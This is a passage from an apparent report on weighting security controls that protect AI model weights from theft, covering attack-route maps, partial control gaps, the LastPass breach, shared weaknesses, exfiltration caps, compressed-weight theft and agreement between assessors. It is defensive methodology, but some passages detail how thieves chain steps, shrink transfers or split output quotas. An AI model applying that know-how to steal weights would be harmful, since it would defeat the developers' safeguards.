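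The difference is large in the seven-step example. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing a credential at step A if the account has no hardware key, and a 5 percent chance if it has one. Putting keys on every account lowers the chance that the weights are stolen from 26.4 to 14.5 percent. If only 90 percent of accounts have keys and the control gets nine tenths of the credit, the estimate is 15.7 percent. But if the attacker looks for accounts without keys, and those accounts can reach the same systems, the chance is still 26.4 percent.

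An assessor should therefore measure coverage over the accounts, machines and copies that lead to the model weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark does this by requiring hardware keys for direct access to the weights, for code that can access them, and for settings that affect the system's security. A developer could meet that requirement with keys on half its accounts or fail it with keys on 99 percent. The same applies to step C. RAND warns that there must be no way around a second person's approval, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files.

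Partial coverage is worth more when an attacker risks detection by searching for gaps. If each try had a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that staff act on, 22 tries would set off at least one about two times in three.

A gap in *strength* means a control stops some attackers but not others. At SL1, RAND accepts login codes from text messages or an app, which stop someone who has only guessed a password. They do less against a thief who tricks an employee into typing the code into a fake login page. The score for such a control depends on the attacker. If it stops nearly all OC1 attackers and hardly any OC3 attackers, it should get nearly full credit in an assessment against OC1 and almost none against OC3. Averaging the two scores to about half credit would understate the control's value against OC1 and overstate it against OC3.

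A control has a gap in *speed* when it works too late. For example, an alarm might take two days to reach the right person when the theft takes only one. The alarm may still help the developer prepare for misuse of the stolen model, but it deserves no credit for preventing the theft. Software updates can also come too late. For production systems, RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days to install a security update, while SL3 allows seven for a critical one. A developer that takes 21 days is exposed for two weeks longer than SL3 permits each time a critical update comes out, and a patient thief can wait for such a period.

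### Scoring along the route

After estimating how a partial gap changes the attacker's chance of success at a step, the assessor enters the new chance into the map. Suppose a developer can do only one of two projects. The first improves the second-person approval at C and the search for extra copies at F, halving the attacker's chance at each. The second removes the extra copy, which closes F completely but leaves C unchanged.

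Halving both chances gives 0.2 at C and 0.25 at F, and the calculation runs as before:

1. If the attacker has a credential, the chance of getting through C or F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4.
2. Without a credential, the attacker needs B and C, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
3. Each case is equally likely, so the average is 0.22. Adding the insider at E raises it to 0.298.
4. Sending the file out works half the time, which leaves 0.149. Adding the drive at G gives 0.192.

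The two half measures lower the chance of theft from 26.4 to 19.2 percent. This is slightly better than closing F alone, which lowers it to 20.0 percent.

Adding the credits gives the opposite ranking. Halving C alone reduces the chance of theft by 0.030 and halving F alone reduces it by 0.032. The total is 0.062, less than the 0.064 from closing F. C and F are complements, so halving both reduces the chance of theft by 0.011 more than this total. Slightly different estimates could change which project ranks higher, but adding the credits would still understate the benefit of halving both.

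The calculation also assumes that the attacker searches for the extra copy only once, but an attacker inside the network may be able to search again the next day in a different place. The table below shows what happens if every search has the same independent chance of success and the attacker still gets one try at each of the other steps.

| Searches for the extra copy | No change | Halve the chances at C and F | Close F |
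|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 24.8% | 20.0% |
| Unlimited | 32.8% | 32.0% | 20.0% |

Removing the copy is already the better project when the thief gets two searches. If the thief can search without limit, the half measures achieve almost nothing, because the thief will eventually find a copy that is only half hidden but can't find one that has been removed.

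Before giving partial credit, an assessor should ask what happens when an attempt fails. Partial credit is easier to justify at C, where a failed attempt means that a colleague has turned down a strange request and may report it, so the thief may not get many more chances. A failed search at F may leave no trace.

### Six small gaps at LastPass

The password manager LastPass stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault." In 2022, someone copied a backup of its customer database. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company's British subsidiary £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes the chain of events in enough detail to map it.

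To read the backup, a thief needed an access key for the cloud storage and a second key that unlocked the data. LastPass kept the second key in encrypted form among its source code. The means to decrypt it was in the work vaults of four senior engineers. The theft went as follows:

1. An intruder took over a software developer's company laptop, by a method that investigators could not establish. By following the developer's own successful login, the intruder entered the development environment and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. The haul included the encrypted key.
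2. An alarm on August 11 revealed this intrusion. LastPass rebuilt the environment and replaced the credentials it thought were at risk, including the storage access keys. It believed the encrypted key was still safe, because the means to decrypt it was elsewhere.
3. On August 12, an intruder took over the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a media program, and installed software that recorded keystrokes.
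4. The engineer used that computer to open both a personal vault and a work vault. The two were linked, so one master password opened both. The intruder captured the password and got past the second login check with a stolen cookie, a small file that marks a device as trusted.
5. The work vault held the storage access key and the means to decrypt the second key. The intruder exported its contents on August 20, after LastPass had replaced the access keys.
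6. The copying ran from August 19 to September 22. The first alarm came on October 15, and confusion over who should deal with it kept it from LastPass's security team until November 2.

The laptop break-in came first, although RAND describes the breach as starting with the flaw on the home computer. Neither break-in was enough alone, because the key taken through the laptop was encrypted and the means to decrypt it were in the vault. In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, Toubba (2023), LastPass's chief executive, told customers that the company had declared the first incident closed. It learned only later that the thief had used the stolen information to choose targets for the second. The ICO has no proof that the same people carried out both.

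An assessor who had looked at each gap separately before the theft might have judged them like this:

| Gap | Type | Likely judgment alone | Part in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass did not treat the stolen encrypted key as compromised | Strength | Minor, since the thief could not decrypt it | Unlocked the backup once the thief had the vault |
| Staff could open work vaults on home computers | Coverage | Moderate, since the vault still needed a password and a second check | Put company keys within reach of a home computer |
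| One engineer's home computer ran old media software | Coverage | Close to zero, since the software had nothing to do with work | Let the thief record keystrokes |
| One master password opened two linked vaults | Strength | Minor, since LastPass also promoted the feature to customers | Gave the thief the work vault's password |
| The second login check accepted a stolen cookie | Strength | Minor, since a second check was in place | Let the thief log in remotely |
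| The alarm's mailing list included only one LastPass engineer | Speed | Minor, since the alarm worked | Cost 18 days after the copying had ended |

The gaps weren't independent, and the intruder had only two main obstacles, the laptop and the home computer. The master password came from the home computer, and once the intruder had taken over that machine, the linked vaults and the weak second check added little resistance. If each of the six controls had earned 0.9, the average would have been a reassuring 90 percent. Multiplying would have been even more reassuring, since an assessor who read each of the first five gaps as an independent 10 percent chance would have put the whole chain at one in 100,000.

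The case also shows that a strong control can cover one route and miss another. LastPass told the ICO that staff could enter its internal network remotely only from a company laptop, through an encrypted connection with a second login check. That control would have scored nearly full marks. But the engineer could open their vault, which held the keys to the backup, over the internet from a personal device. The ICO based its findings on that practice and on the linked accounts. It also noted that LastPass was certified to ISO 27001, an international security standard, during the period under investigation, and that the standard calls for registering and protecting the devices staff use.

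The encryption on the passwords in customers' vaults did hold, because only the customers had the master passwords that could unlock them. The ICO found no evidence that the thief had read the vault passwords. But Toubba reported that the thief also took an encrypted database used for login checks, along with its separately stored key. LastPass held that key itself, unlike the master passwords, so a thief who got far enough into its systems could get both the key and the data.

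This chain is easier to see afterward than beforehand. To find it, an assessor would have had to ask where the decryption keys were kept, who could access them, and from which devices. Assessors ordinarily ask these questions when mapping attack routes, but a checklist item on whether backups are encrypted would not lead them to.

### When one capability defeats several controls

Suppose a route has three steps, and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of defeating the control at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the route is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent. But suppose one capability defeats all three controls, such as the ability to exploit a flaw in the login system they share. If the attacker has a 20 percent chance of having that capability, the chance of completing the route is 20 percent. The chance of defeating each control is the same in both cases,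 but the attacker is 25 times more likely to complete the route in the second.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker can defeat all three controls with one method, and the overall chance of getting past each control is still 20 percent. The chance of completing the route is then 1.7 percent, more than double the 0.8 percent it would be if the controls failed independently. If the chance of the shared weakness is 10 percent, the chance of completing the route is just over 10 percent, and the strength of each individual control hardly matters.

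Dependence makes less difference where the steps are easy or the attacker has other ways in. In the seven-step example, suppose a flaw in the login system would defeat both the hardware keys at A and the approval at C. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of having such a flaw, and the overall chances at A and C stay the same, the chance of theft rises only from 26.4 to 26.9 percent, because the attacker already had good odds at both steps and still has to get the file out at D. An assessor with limited time should look for shared weaknesses on routes that seem safe because they have several hard steps in a row.

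Dependence between alternative routes has the opposite effect. If two routes rely on the same unknown flaw, an attacker who lacks it fails on both, so the second route adds less to the total than an independent route would.

RAND warns that when many operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than its feasibility scores indicate. Ten independent attempts at the three-step route raise the chance from 0.8 to 7.7 percent, since 1 − 0.992¹⁰ = 0.077.

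For a shared weakness, the chance of success depends on whether one attacker tries repeatedly or several attackers try. If one attacker has a 20 percent chance of having the necessary capability, the chance of success stays at 20 percent over ten attempts, because an attacker who lacks the capability may fail every time for the same reason. With ten unrelated attackers, each with a 20 percent chance of having it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. The assessor therefore needs to state whether the result covers one attempt, one attacker over a year, or every attacker in the class over a year. Two assessors who agree on every step could still report very different figures if their results cover different cases.

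### Counting unknown flaws and independent layers

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that an attacker knows about a software flaw that the developer doesn't. Lingyu Wang and colleagues proposed a measure, k-zero-day safety, that doesn't require that estimate. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. The measure, k, is the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach a particular target. A higher k is better, and k is zero if the attacker needs none.

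The word "different" accounts for one kind of dependence. A thief who has to break into three servers in a row may need three zero-days if each server runs different software. If all three run the same program, one flaw could open them all, so the route counts as needing only one. Adding a fourth identical server would lengthen the route without raising k.

A target's k is the number of unknown flaws an attacker needs on its weakest route. In the theft example it is zero, because an attacker can trick an employee into giving up a credential, find the extra copy and send it out without using any unknown flaw. The known part of the LastPass chain also needed none, since a fix for the Plex flaw already existed, but investigators don't know how the first laptop was compromised. Developers therefore have to close the routes that need no unknown flaw before they can use k to assess the harder ones.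 The measure also treats every zero-day as equally hard to find, and an assessor would need to extend it to cover bribery or stolen drives.

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the requirement covers more than software. The number rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days and more methods that defenders haven't thought of. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would stay secure even if all the others had failed completely. Testers try each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed. This standard is much stricter than counting the controls on a route.

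In the theft example, step G fails the SL3 test because the guards are the only thing between the thief and a readable drive. Route A-C-D has three controls, but the hardware keys and the second-person approval count as a single layer if they use the same login system. The cap on outgoing data counts as a full layer only if someone notices the transfer while it is running. If that person relies on logs that the thief can switch off by taking over the login system, the route may have only one independent layer.

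The table below uses invented numbers to show why independence matters more than the number of layers. It assumes an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past each layer and compares fully independent layers with layers that share a 1 percent chance of failing together.

| Layers | Chance of getting past all, fully independent | Chance with a 1 percent shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% |
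| 4 | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

If the layers share a weakness, going from four to eight adds almost no protection. The developer would do better to find the weakness, such as one administrator who can change every layer or one supplier whose equipment is in all of them. RAND doesn't give a calculation behind these numbers. Some of its experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The required number of layers is best read as a demand for large safety margins. An assessor should give no credit for an extra layer until someone has checked what it shares with the others.

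### How much a slow transfer is worth

The cap on outgoing data at step D is a partial control by design. At one megabyte per second, stealing a 2-terabyte file takes about 23 days, which is enough only if staff notice the transfer and stop it in that time. At LastPass, the first alarm came 57 days after the copying began and the security team heard about it after 75, so a 23-day delay would have made no difference.

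*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to connect the two times. If defenders have the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, and the transfer takes T days, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. With a 5 percent chance of detection per day, a thief who needs 23 days succeeds 31 percent of the time. Using that figure for step D lowers the chance of theft in the example from 26.4 percent to about 18 percent.

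But the thief may not have to send the whole file. Brown and colleagues found that compressing a model specifically for theft could cut the transfer time from months to days, although they tested this mainly on small open models. RAND had already advised developers setting a cap to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size.

With that margin, the transfer takes 2.3 days instead of 23, and the thief finishes unnoticed 89 percent of the time. The chance of theft in the example rises to about 43 percent. An assessor who used the file's full size would have rated the same cap as a strong control. For the transfer to take 23 days again, the developer would have to lower the cap to a tenth of a megabyte per second.

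RAND suggests a far stricter limit than the cap in the example. At SL4, it says hardware should limit all network output from the protected systems to a small share of the model's size per year. It gives 5 percent as an illustration and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For a 2-terabyte file, 5 percent is 100 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years and a copy a tenth of the size would take two. The example's cap of one megabyte per second allows more than 31 terabytes a year, enough for almost 16 full copies. A developer with either limit could truthfully report that it limits outgoing data.

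An attacker can also chain small allowances. One of RAND's options for SL3 gives each approved researcher an output quota, such as one gigabyte a month, and limits how many accounts get one, for example to 50. A thief with one account would need about 167 years to take 2 terabytes. A thief with all 50 would need 40 months, or four months if a tenth as much data is enough. The assessor should score the total that can leave through all accounts together, and check whether compromising one login system would give a thief access to all of them.

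If a test shows that staff notice and stop a slow transfer within three days, the assessor can compare those three days with the shortest plausible transfer. Without such a test, the transfer time alone doesn't justify lowering the attacker's chance at D.

### When an extra step costs the attacker little

Longer routes look safer under most of the methods described so far, because every step adds cost or lowers the chance of success. That is reasonable when each step takes a skilled person days of work, but some attackers have already done most of that work. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that an attack costs $500,000 because that is the price of finding or buying a browser flaw. A state that already has the flaw and the team to use it spends far less on the next operation. Ready-made toolkits also reduce the work, letting people with very little expertise probe systems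 for known flaws.

AI systems that carry out attack steps in sequence can lower the cost further, because they reduce the skilled human work needed at each step and can run many attempts at once. The effect on the theft example depends on which steps get cheaper. Suppose automation cuts the cost of the five digital steps (A, B, C, D and F) to a tenth and leaves the costs of bribery and drive theft unchanged.

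| Route | Original cost | Cost with cheaper digital steps |
|---|---|---|
| A-F-D | 160 | 16 |
| A-C-D | 310 | 31 |
| B-C-D | 400 | 40 |
| E-D | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| G | 2,000 | 2,000 |

An attacker with a budget of 100 could not afford any of the routes before, but can now afford any of the first three. The second-person approval at C used to add 150 to the cost of a theft for an attacker who had a credential but could not find the extra copy, and now it adds 15. The approval hasn't changed, but it protects less against an attacker limited by money.

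The attacker can also make more attempts when each step uses less of the budget. A budget of 160 used to cover one try at A-F-D, with a 12.5 percent chance of success. It now covers ten, and if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 74 percent. Real tries would be less independent, since a control that stops an automated attack once will often stop it again, and defenders may notice the repetition.

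As attacks take less labor, controls whose strength doesn't depend on that labor keep more of their value. A hardware limit on output still takes the same time to get through, and an attacker without the key to an encrypted drive still can't read it. A control that works mainly by being tedious to get around, such as a complicated network layout, loses value much faster.

An assessor can test for this by recalculating the result with each digital step at a tenth of the cost and with ten attempts instead of one. If a route changes from unaffordable to affordable, its length was its main protection, and it needs a control that stops the attacker. The estimates should also be dated, because RAND cautioned that its own scores, from 2024, describe current feasibility and could change substantially. To update them, an assessor should look for tests that require an AI system to complete a whole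 chain, because success at separate steps doesn't show whether the system can use what it gains at one step to carry out the next.

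## Getting the same weights from different assessors

Every calculation so far has used one map and one set of estimates. A second assessor who visits the same developer may draw different routes, attach the controls to different steps, enter different numbers or choose a different formula. Each of these differences can change the control weights and needs its own remedy, so the assessors should find out where they differ before they argue about the score.

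### Drawing the routes

Splitting step B (exploiting unpatched software) changes the route counts, just as splitting step A did. If one assessor keeps B whole and another divides it into three kinds of software flaw, the first assessor's map has five routes and the second's has seven.

| Control on step | Routes with B as one step | Routes with B split into three |
|---|---|---|
| D | 4 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
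| C | 2 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| E, F and G | 1 each | 1 each |

C and A were tied, but C now counts twice as much as A. The software updates on step B rise from joint last to third, ahead of the hardware keys on A, because one update program covers all three kinds of flaw.

Structural importance needs no probabilities but has the same weakness. A and C were tied on the original map, but after the split C decides the outcome in 22 of 256 combinations and A in 10.

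Using probabilities can avoid the problem only if the three new chances still combine to B's old value of 0.2. If the flaws are independent and equally likely to work, each needs a chance of 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or about 0.072. Someone who considers each kind of flaw separately could easily enter 0.2 three times, which gives a combined chance of 0.49. The chance of theft then rises from 26.4 to 28.9 percent, and the risk reduction from closing B rises from 0.017 to 0.042, which moves the updates from last place to fifth.

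A written rule can keep the size of the steps consistent. It could tell assessors to split a step only if a control on the assessment list would stop one part and not another, or if the parts lead to different places on the map. Step B would then stay whole, because updates cover all three kinds of flaw and each leads to the main store. Step A would split if the list included login codes sent by text message, which work better against password guessing than against phishing. The rule has to refer to the controls on the list, because step sizes would differ between developers' maps if it referred to the controls each developer already has.

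Two RAND reports show that one organization can list similar attacks differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories from RAND's 2024 report, but listed 44 attack vectors for algorithmic insights instead of 38 for model weights. The four conventional digital categories shrank from 15 entries to 10, while nontrivial access to data or networks grew from three to nine. Part of the change reflects the different target, since an insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the later report marks six of its 44 entries for that reason. But the later list also adds an unmarked entry for removing devices and storage, although thieves could already remove a drive in 2024, and it drops the entry for guessing passwords. An assessor who turned each entry into a step would get more physical routes from the later list.

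Leaving out a route can distort the assessment more than splitting one. If an assessor wrongly believed that the machine with unpatched software could reach the extra copy, the map would gain route B-F-D, and the calculated chance of theft would rise only to 27.7 percent. An assessor who thought of theft purely as hacking might omit step G, the removal of a drive. The calculated chance would then fall to 22.6 percent, and the guards, whose step has the highest Birnbaum importance in the example, would get no weight.

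### Attaching the controls

If the main store also requires a hardware key each time someone opens it, the keys protect step C as well as step A. They then act on three routes instead of two, and their risk reduction rises from 0.133 to 0.167. An assessor can check this in a configuration file, but many attachments depend on how the assessor reads a description.

Security vendors make similar judgments when they label their detection rules (searches for signs of an attack) with ATT&CK techniques, usually by hand. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,251 labeled rules from three commercial products. It looked closely at 37 specific threats, such as named malware, that rules from at least two products mentioned. The vendors had labeled the rules for these threats in "equally-valid but inconsistent ways," so an analyst could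 reach a different conclusion about the same threat depending on the product.

One rule searches for email traffic on an unusual network port, which a family of malware uses to communicate with its operators. The vendor labeled the rule with a technique for sending out stolen data. An assessor who relied on the label might attach the rule to step D of the theft example, but one who read the rule might not, because a thief can send out a large file without using email.

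Virkud and colleagues also found little overlap between the products on exfiltration. Of ATT&CK's nine exfiltration techniques, four had a rule in at least one product and only one had a rule in all three. These differences partly reflect what each vendor chose to build, not just disagreement over labels. But they are another reason not to assume that two products with the same ATT&CK label give the same protection at step D.

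Software can match controls to techniques consistently. *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration* (2026) describes a test of four programs on 1,189 NIST controls and enhancements. Each program could suggest up to five techniques per control, and the researchers compared the suggestions with the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping. The best program found at least one matching technique for 880 controls, or 74 percent, the paper's headline figure. But it found only about 2 percent of all the links in the mapping.

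The limit of five explains some of that shortfall, since a broad control can have many more links, but an assessor still could not use the output as a full list of the steps a control affects. Some of the apparent errors may be correct links. For example, one program linked NIST's control on protecting boot firmware to a technique for tampering with a computer before its operating system loads, which the experts' mapping did not include. The test can't show how closely a second team of experts would have matched the first, because it used only one expert mapping.

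### Entering the numbers

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, is a useful test case because it standardizes almost everything except the rater's judgment. Every rater answers the same eight questions by choosing from the same lists of options, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked each to rate four flaws. Even for very common types of flaw, the users disagreed about whether an attacker could work over a network, whether a victim had to do something, and whether the damage spread beyond the flawed component. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68 percent changed at least one flaw's severity category.

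The 68 percent is the share of people who changed at least one rating, so the share of ratings that changed can be much lower. Each person gave four ratings, and a one-in-four chance of changing each would produce this figure, since 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. That is still a lot of change for people judging the same descriptions twice. In an earlier study of 384 raters, summarized by Wunder and colleagues, 38 percent of ratings gave a different severity from the US national database of flaws.

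Better-qualified assessors may still disagree. Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes had more to do with CVSS itself, including its problematic questions, than with assessors' experience or knowledge of the documentation. Clearer questions might therefore help more than better assessors. A longer manual probably wouldn't help, because 30 percent of the users had never read the existing documentation.

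One disputed rating can change the ranking of controls in the theft example. Singhal and Ou's conversion gives a flaw a 0.2 chance of success if the attack is highly complex and 0.9 if it isn't. Participants in a preliminary survey for the CVSS study found such ratings hard to make without knowing the software. If one assessor enters 0.2 at step B and another enters 0.9, the risk reduction from closing C rises from 0.060 to 0.120, while the reduction from closing A falls from 0.133 to 0.073. The hardware keys drop from second place to fourth, even though the assessors disagreed about a different step.

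CVSS doesn't cover bribery or stolen drives, so the numbers for those attacks have to come from experts. RAND asked its experts for feasibility scores, showed them draft results, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. It encouraged them to comment on scores they thought were wrong and set aside any claim contradicted by documented attacks.

RAND found that experts agreed much more about attackers in OC1 to OC3 than about those in OC4 and OC5. Opinions varied especially on side-channel attacks and "direct access to zero-days at scale." Most experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain. An assessment against OC3 is therefore more likely to produce consistent numbers than one against a state. But the published table gives a single score for each vector and attacker class, so a reader can't tell whether everyone accepted a 3 or some experts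 chose 1 and others 5.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts individually. They describe their method as asking the experts whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and converting the combined answers to a five-point scale, though another passage describes direct ratings from 1 to 5. If the scores come from the share of yes answers, a 3 means that the panel was split. In RAND's 2024 report, a 3 meant a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. An assessor should not enter scores from both reports on one map as if they measured the same thing.

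The experts in the later study also agreed more about the lower security levels. They split largely by profession over advanced physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as shielding against leaked emissions were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A similar split over step G could change the developer's priorities. If one assessor puts the chance of a stolen drive at 5 percent and another at 25 percent, they will disagree about whether the developer should close D or G first. Two cybersecurity specialists might also agree on an estimate for G that is wrong.

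### Asking for ranges

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a more structured way to collect estimates of how much AI helps attackers. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached took part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They did this alone, discussed the results in an online workshop, and then estimated again alone. This is a version of the Delphi method, which FedRAMP's team also used.

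Ranges are useful only if people widen them when they are unsure. A specialist whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to doubt it, and should give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each specialist followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Scores went from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some specialists made guesses far from the group's without giving suitably wide ranges, although the group could have been wrong.

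The specialists disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of the damage, than about probabilities. This may just be because a probability can't exceed 1. Costs have no such limit, so assessors may find it harder to agree on the costs used in the cheapest-route rule than on chances of success.

Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, produce estimates in the roles of five specialists. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Estimates also varied less among the simulated specialists than among the real ones, which the researchers note could be genuine agreement or just a lack of variety. Because the five roles share one model's training, an assessor shouldn't count them as five opinions or use them in place of the second assessor.

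When they combined the estimates, Murray and colleagues had the computer take all the values in a given calculation from the same specialist. In the theft example, suppose an optimist halves every chance and a pessimist raises every chance by half. The optimist gets a 6.4 percent chance of theft and the pessimist gets 60.4 percent, which average 33.4 percent. If the computer instead picked one of the two at random for each step, the average would be 26.4 percent, the same as with the original estimates. Most of the combinations would also mix high and low chances in a way that neither person believes, which would hide how far apart the two are.

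### Choosing the formula

Kendall's tau is a simple way to compare two rankings. It is the number of pairs of controls that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

The optimist and the pessimist agree on which control reduces risk more in 17 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven controls, which gives a tau of 0.62. They agree fairly well about which controls matter most, even though their estimates of the chance of theft differ more than ninefold.

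If the two assessors use the same numbers but one ranks the controls by Birnbaum importance and the other by risk reduction, only 13 of the 21 pairs are in the same order, and tau falls to 0.24. In this example, the choice of formula changes the ranking more than the gap between an optimist and a pessimist does. Assessors can easily remove this disagreement by naming the formula before they start, but CVSS shows that they will still have to work on the other three.

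### A protocol for two assessors

The studies above test labels, ratings and estimates separately. None of them had two people map the routes to the same model weights, calculate control weights and compare the results. They also don't show that assessors agree more on questions about single steps than on the broad question of which controls protect the weights most, where RAND's experts disagreed. The protocol below uses the studies' findings, but assessors should try it on a few developers before anyone relies on it.

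1. Both assessors start from the same reference map, with a fixed attacker class, a fixed definition of theft and a rule for the size of steps. They check separately whether each route exists at this developer.
2. Each control comes with a written rule saying when it counts at a step. For example, hardware keys might count at C only if the store asks for one every time someone opens it. The rule appears on the form the assessor fills in, since many people won't look it up in a manual.
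3. For each step, the assessor enters the lowest plausible chance, the best guess, the highest plausible chance and their confidence in the range. The question specifies what counts as one attempt, which earlier steps have succeeded and how long the attacker has.
4. The assessors work without seeing each other's answers or any draft scores. If possible, one has a background in digital security and the other in physical security or insider threats.
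5. They calculate how far they agree before they discuss anything.
6. They then try to settle their differences, and publish a record of what they changed and why.

Giving experts draft scores saves time, as it did for RAND, but it can bias their own scores toward the draft. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an expert who doesn't comment on a score may agree with it or have no opinion.

The assessors should measure agreement on the routes and attachments separately from agreement on the final ranking, because two mistakes can cancel out in the ranking. They also need to ignore the attachments that neither of them marked. With seven controls and seven steps, there are 49 possible attachments. Suppose two assessors each mark seven and have six in common. They agree on 47 of the 49, or 96 percent, but mostly because both left the same 41 blank. Of the eight attachments that at least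 one of them marked, they agree on six, or 75 percent, which is more informative.

Another weakness of tau is that swapping the top two controls lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two, although the first swap could change what the developer does next. The assessors should therefore also report whether they chose the same top control, and discuss any control whose rank differs by, say, three places or more. Only G differs that much between the optimist and the pessimist, ranking second for one and fifth for the other. None of these studies supports a particular threshold for tau, so the assessors should choose one in advance and describe it as a convention.

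When assessors discuss a difference, they should look for a fact that would settle it, such as whether two machines can connect. If no such fact exists, keeping both estimates is better than averaging them. Averaging 5 and 25 percent for step G would produce a figure that neither assessor believes and would hide their disagreement. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing specific numbers, because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. The public record can leave out the details of the routes, because those would help a thief.

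It also helps to have one assessor repeat part of the work several months later without looking at the old answers. If people often disagree with their own earlier judgments, as the CVSS users did, some of the disagreement between two assessors is ordinary inconsistency, which more discussion won't remove.

### Reporting a rank as a range

A single rank doesn't show how much it depends on the estimates. An assessor can check this by changing one chance at a time, recalculating all the control weights, and noting the highest and lowest rank that each control reaches. The table gives these ranks for risk reduction in the theft example, with each chance halved and, separately, raised by half. The last two columns show the results of changing all the chances together.

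| Control on step | Rank with the original estimates | Range when one chance changes | Optimist's rank | Pessimist's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 3–6 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3–6 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 5 | 3–6 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 5–7 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6–7 | 7 | 7 |

The assessor can safely tell the developer that the output cap on D ranks first and that the software updates on B rank near the bottom. F, C and G all range from third to sixth, so their order means little. The estimates aren't precise enough to justify a scorecard that deducts more for a gap at F than for one at C.

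Changing one chance at a time can also make a rank look too certain. G never rises above third place that way, but it comes second for the optimist. It would come first if its chance were 50% higher and every other chance were halved, an unlikely combination that the one-at-a-time test would never reveal.

A computer can draw a value for every step from the assessors' ranges, rank the controls, and repeat this thousands of times. Within each round, all the values should come from the same assessor's ranges. The assessor then reports, for each control, the ranks that cover, for example, the middle 90 percent of the results. If the assessors still disagree about whether a route exists, they should run the calculation with and without it, because there is no good way to average two maps of the routes.

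The resulting ranges of ranks are only as reliable as the estimates people entered. An overconfident assessor will produce narrow ranges, and one who enters very wide estimates will produce ranges from first to last. The calculation also shows which estimates change the ranking, which can save work. In the AI study, one attack scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each specialist, and the whole process took weeks or months. If the budget doesn't cover a second opinion on every step, the assessors can get one for the steps whose ranges move a control several places.

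### What a fixed map can miss

A shared map makes agreement easier partly because it stops assessors from noticing different things. Suppose the reference map has no step F, a forgotten copy on an old research server, because its writers never thought of it. Two assessors could agree on every route, attachment and number and both report a 20.0 percent chance of theft, when the true figure in the example is 26.4 percent. The missing route, A-F-D, is also the cheapest one for the thief. A standard map might have missed the LastPass engineer's home computer in the same way.

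There are several ways to balance the two problems:

| Approach | What assessors can still disagree about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each assessor draws a map | Everything except the formula | The score depends heavily on the assessor |
| One fixed map for every developer | Attachments and numbers | It misses unusual routes and includes some that don't exist |
| A fixed map with routes switched on or off | Also which of the listed routes exist | It still misses routes that nobody listed |
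| A fixed core with a local supplement | Also which routes to add | It takes more work, and supplements vary |

The last option seems best for model weights, because developers' systems differ and a single missed route can be enough for a theft. The assessors first calculate a result from the core map, leaving out routes that don't exist at the developer. They then look for routes specific to that developer and calculate a second result with them included. In the example, they would report 20.0 percent for the core and 26.4 percent with the forgotten copy.

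The supplement needs its own rules, or it will bring back the disagreements that the core removed. Anyone who adds a route should name each step, follow the same rule on step size, and give evidence that the steps connect. The other assessor should check that evidence independently. Both should search for a fixed amount of time, because a longer search will usually find more routes and make the developer look worse.

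That last problem doesn't go away completely. A developer that opens its systems to the assessors may get a longer supplement than one that reveals little. Comparing developers only on the core result would be fairer, but it could hide an unusual route that is open. The assessors should therefore publish both results and state how much access they had.

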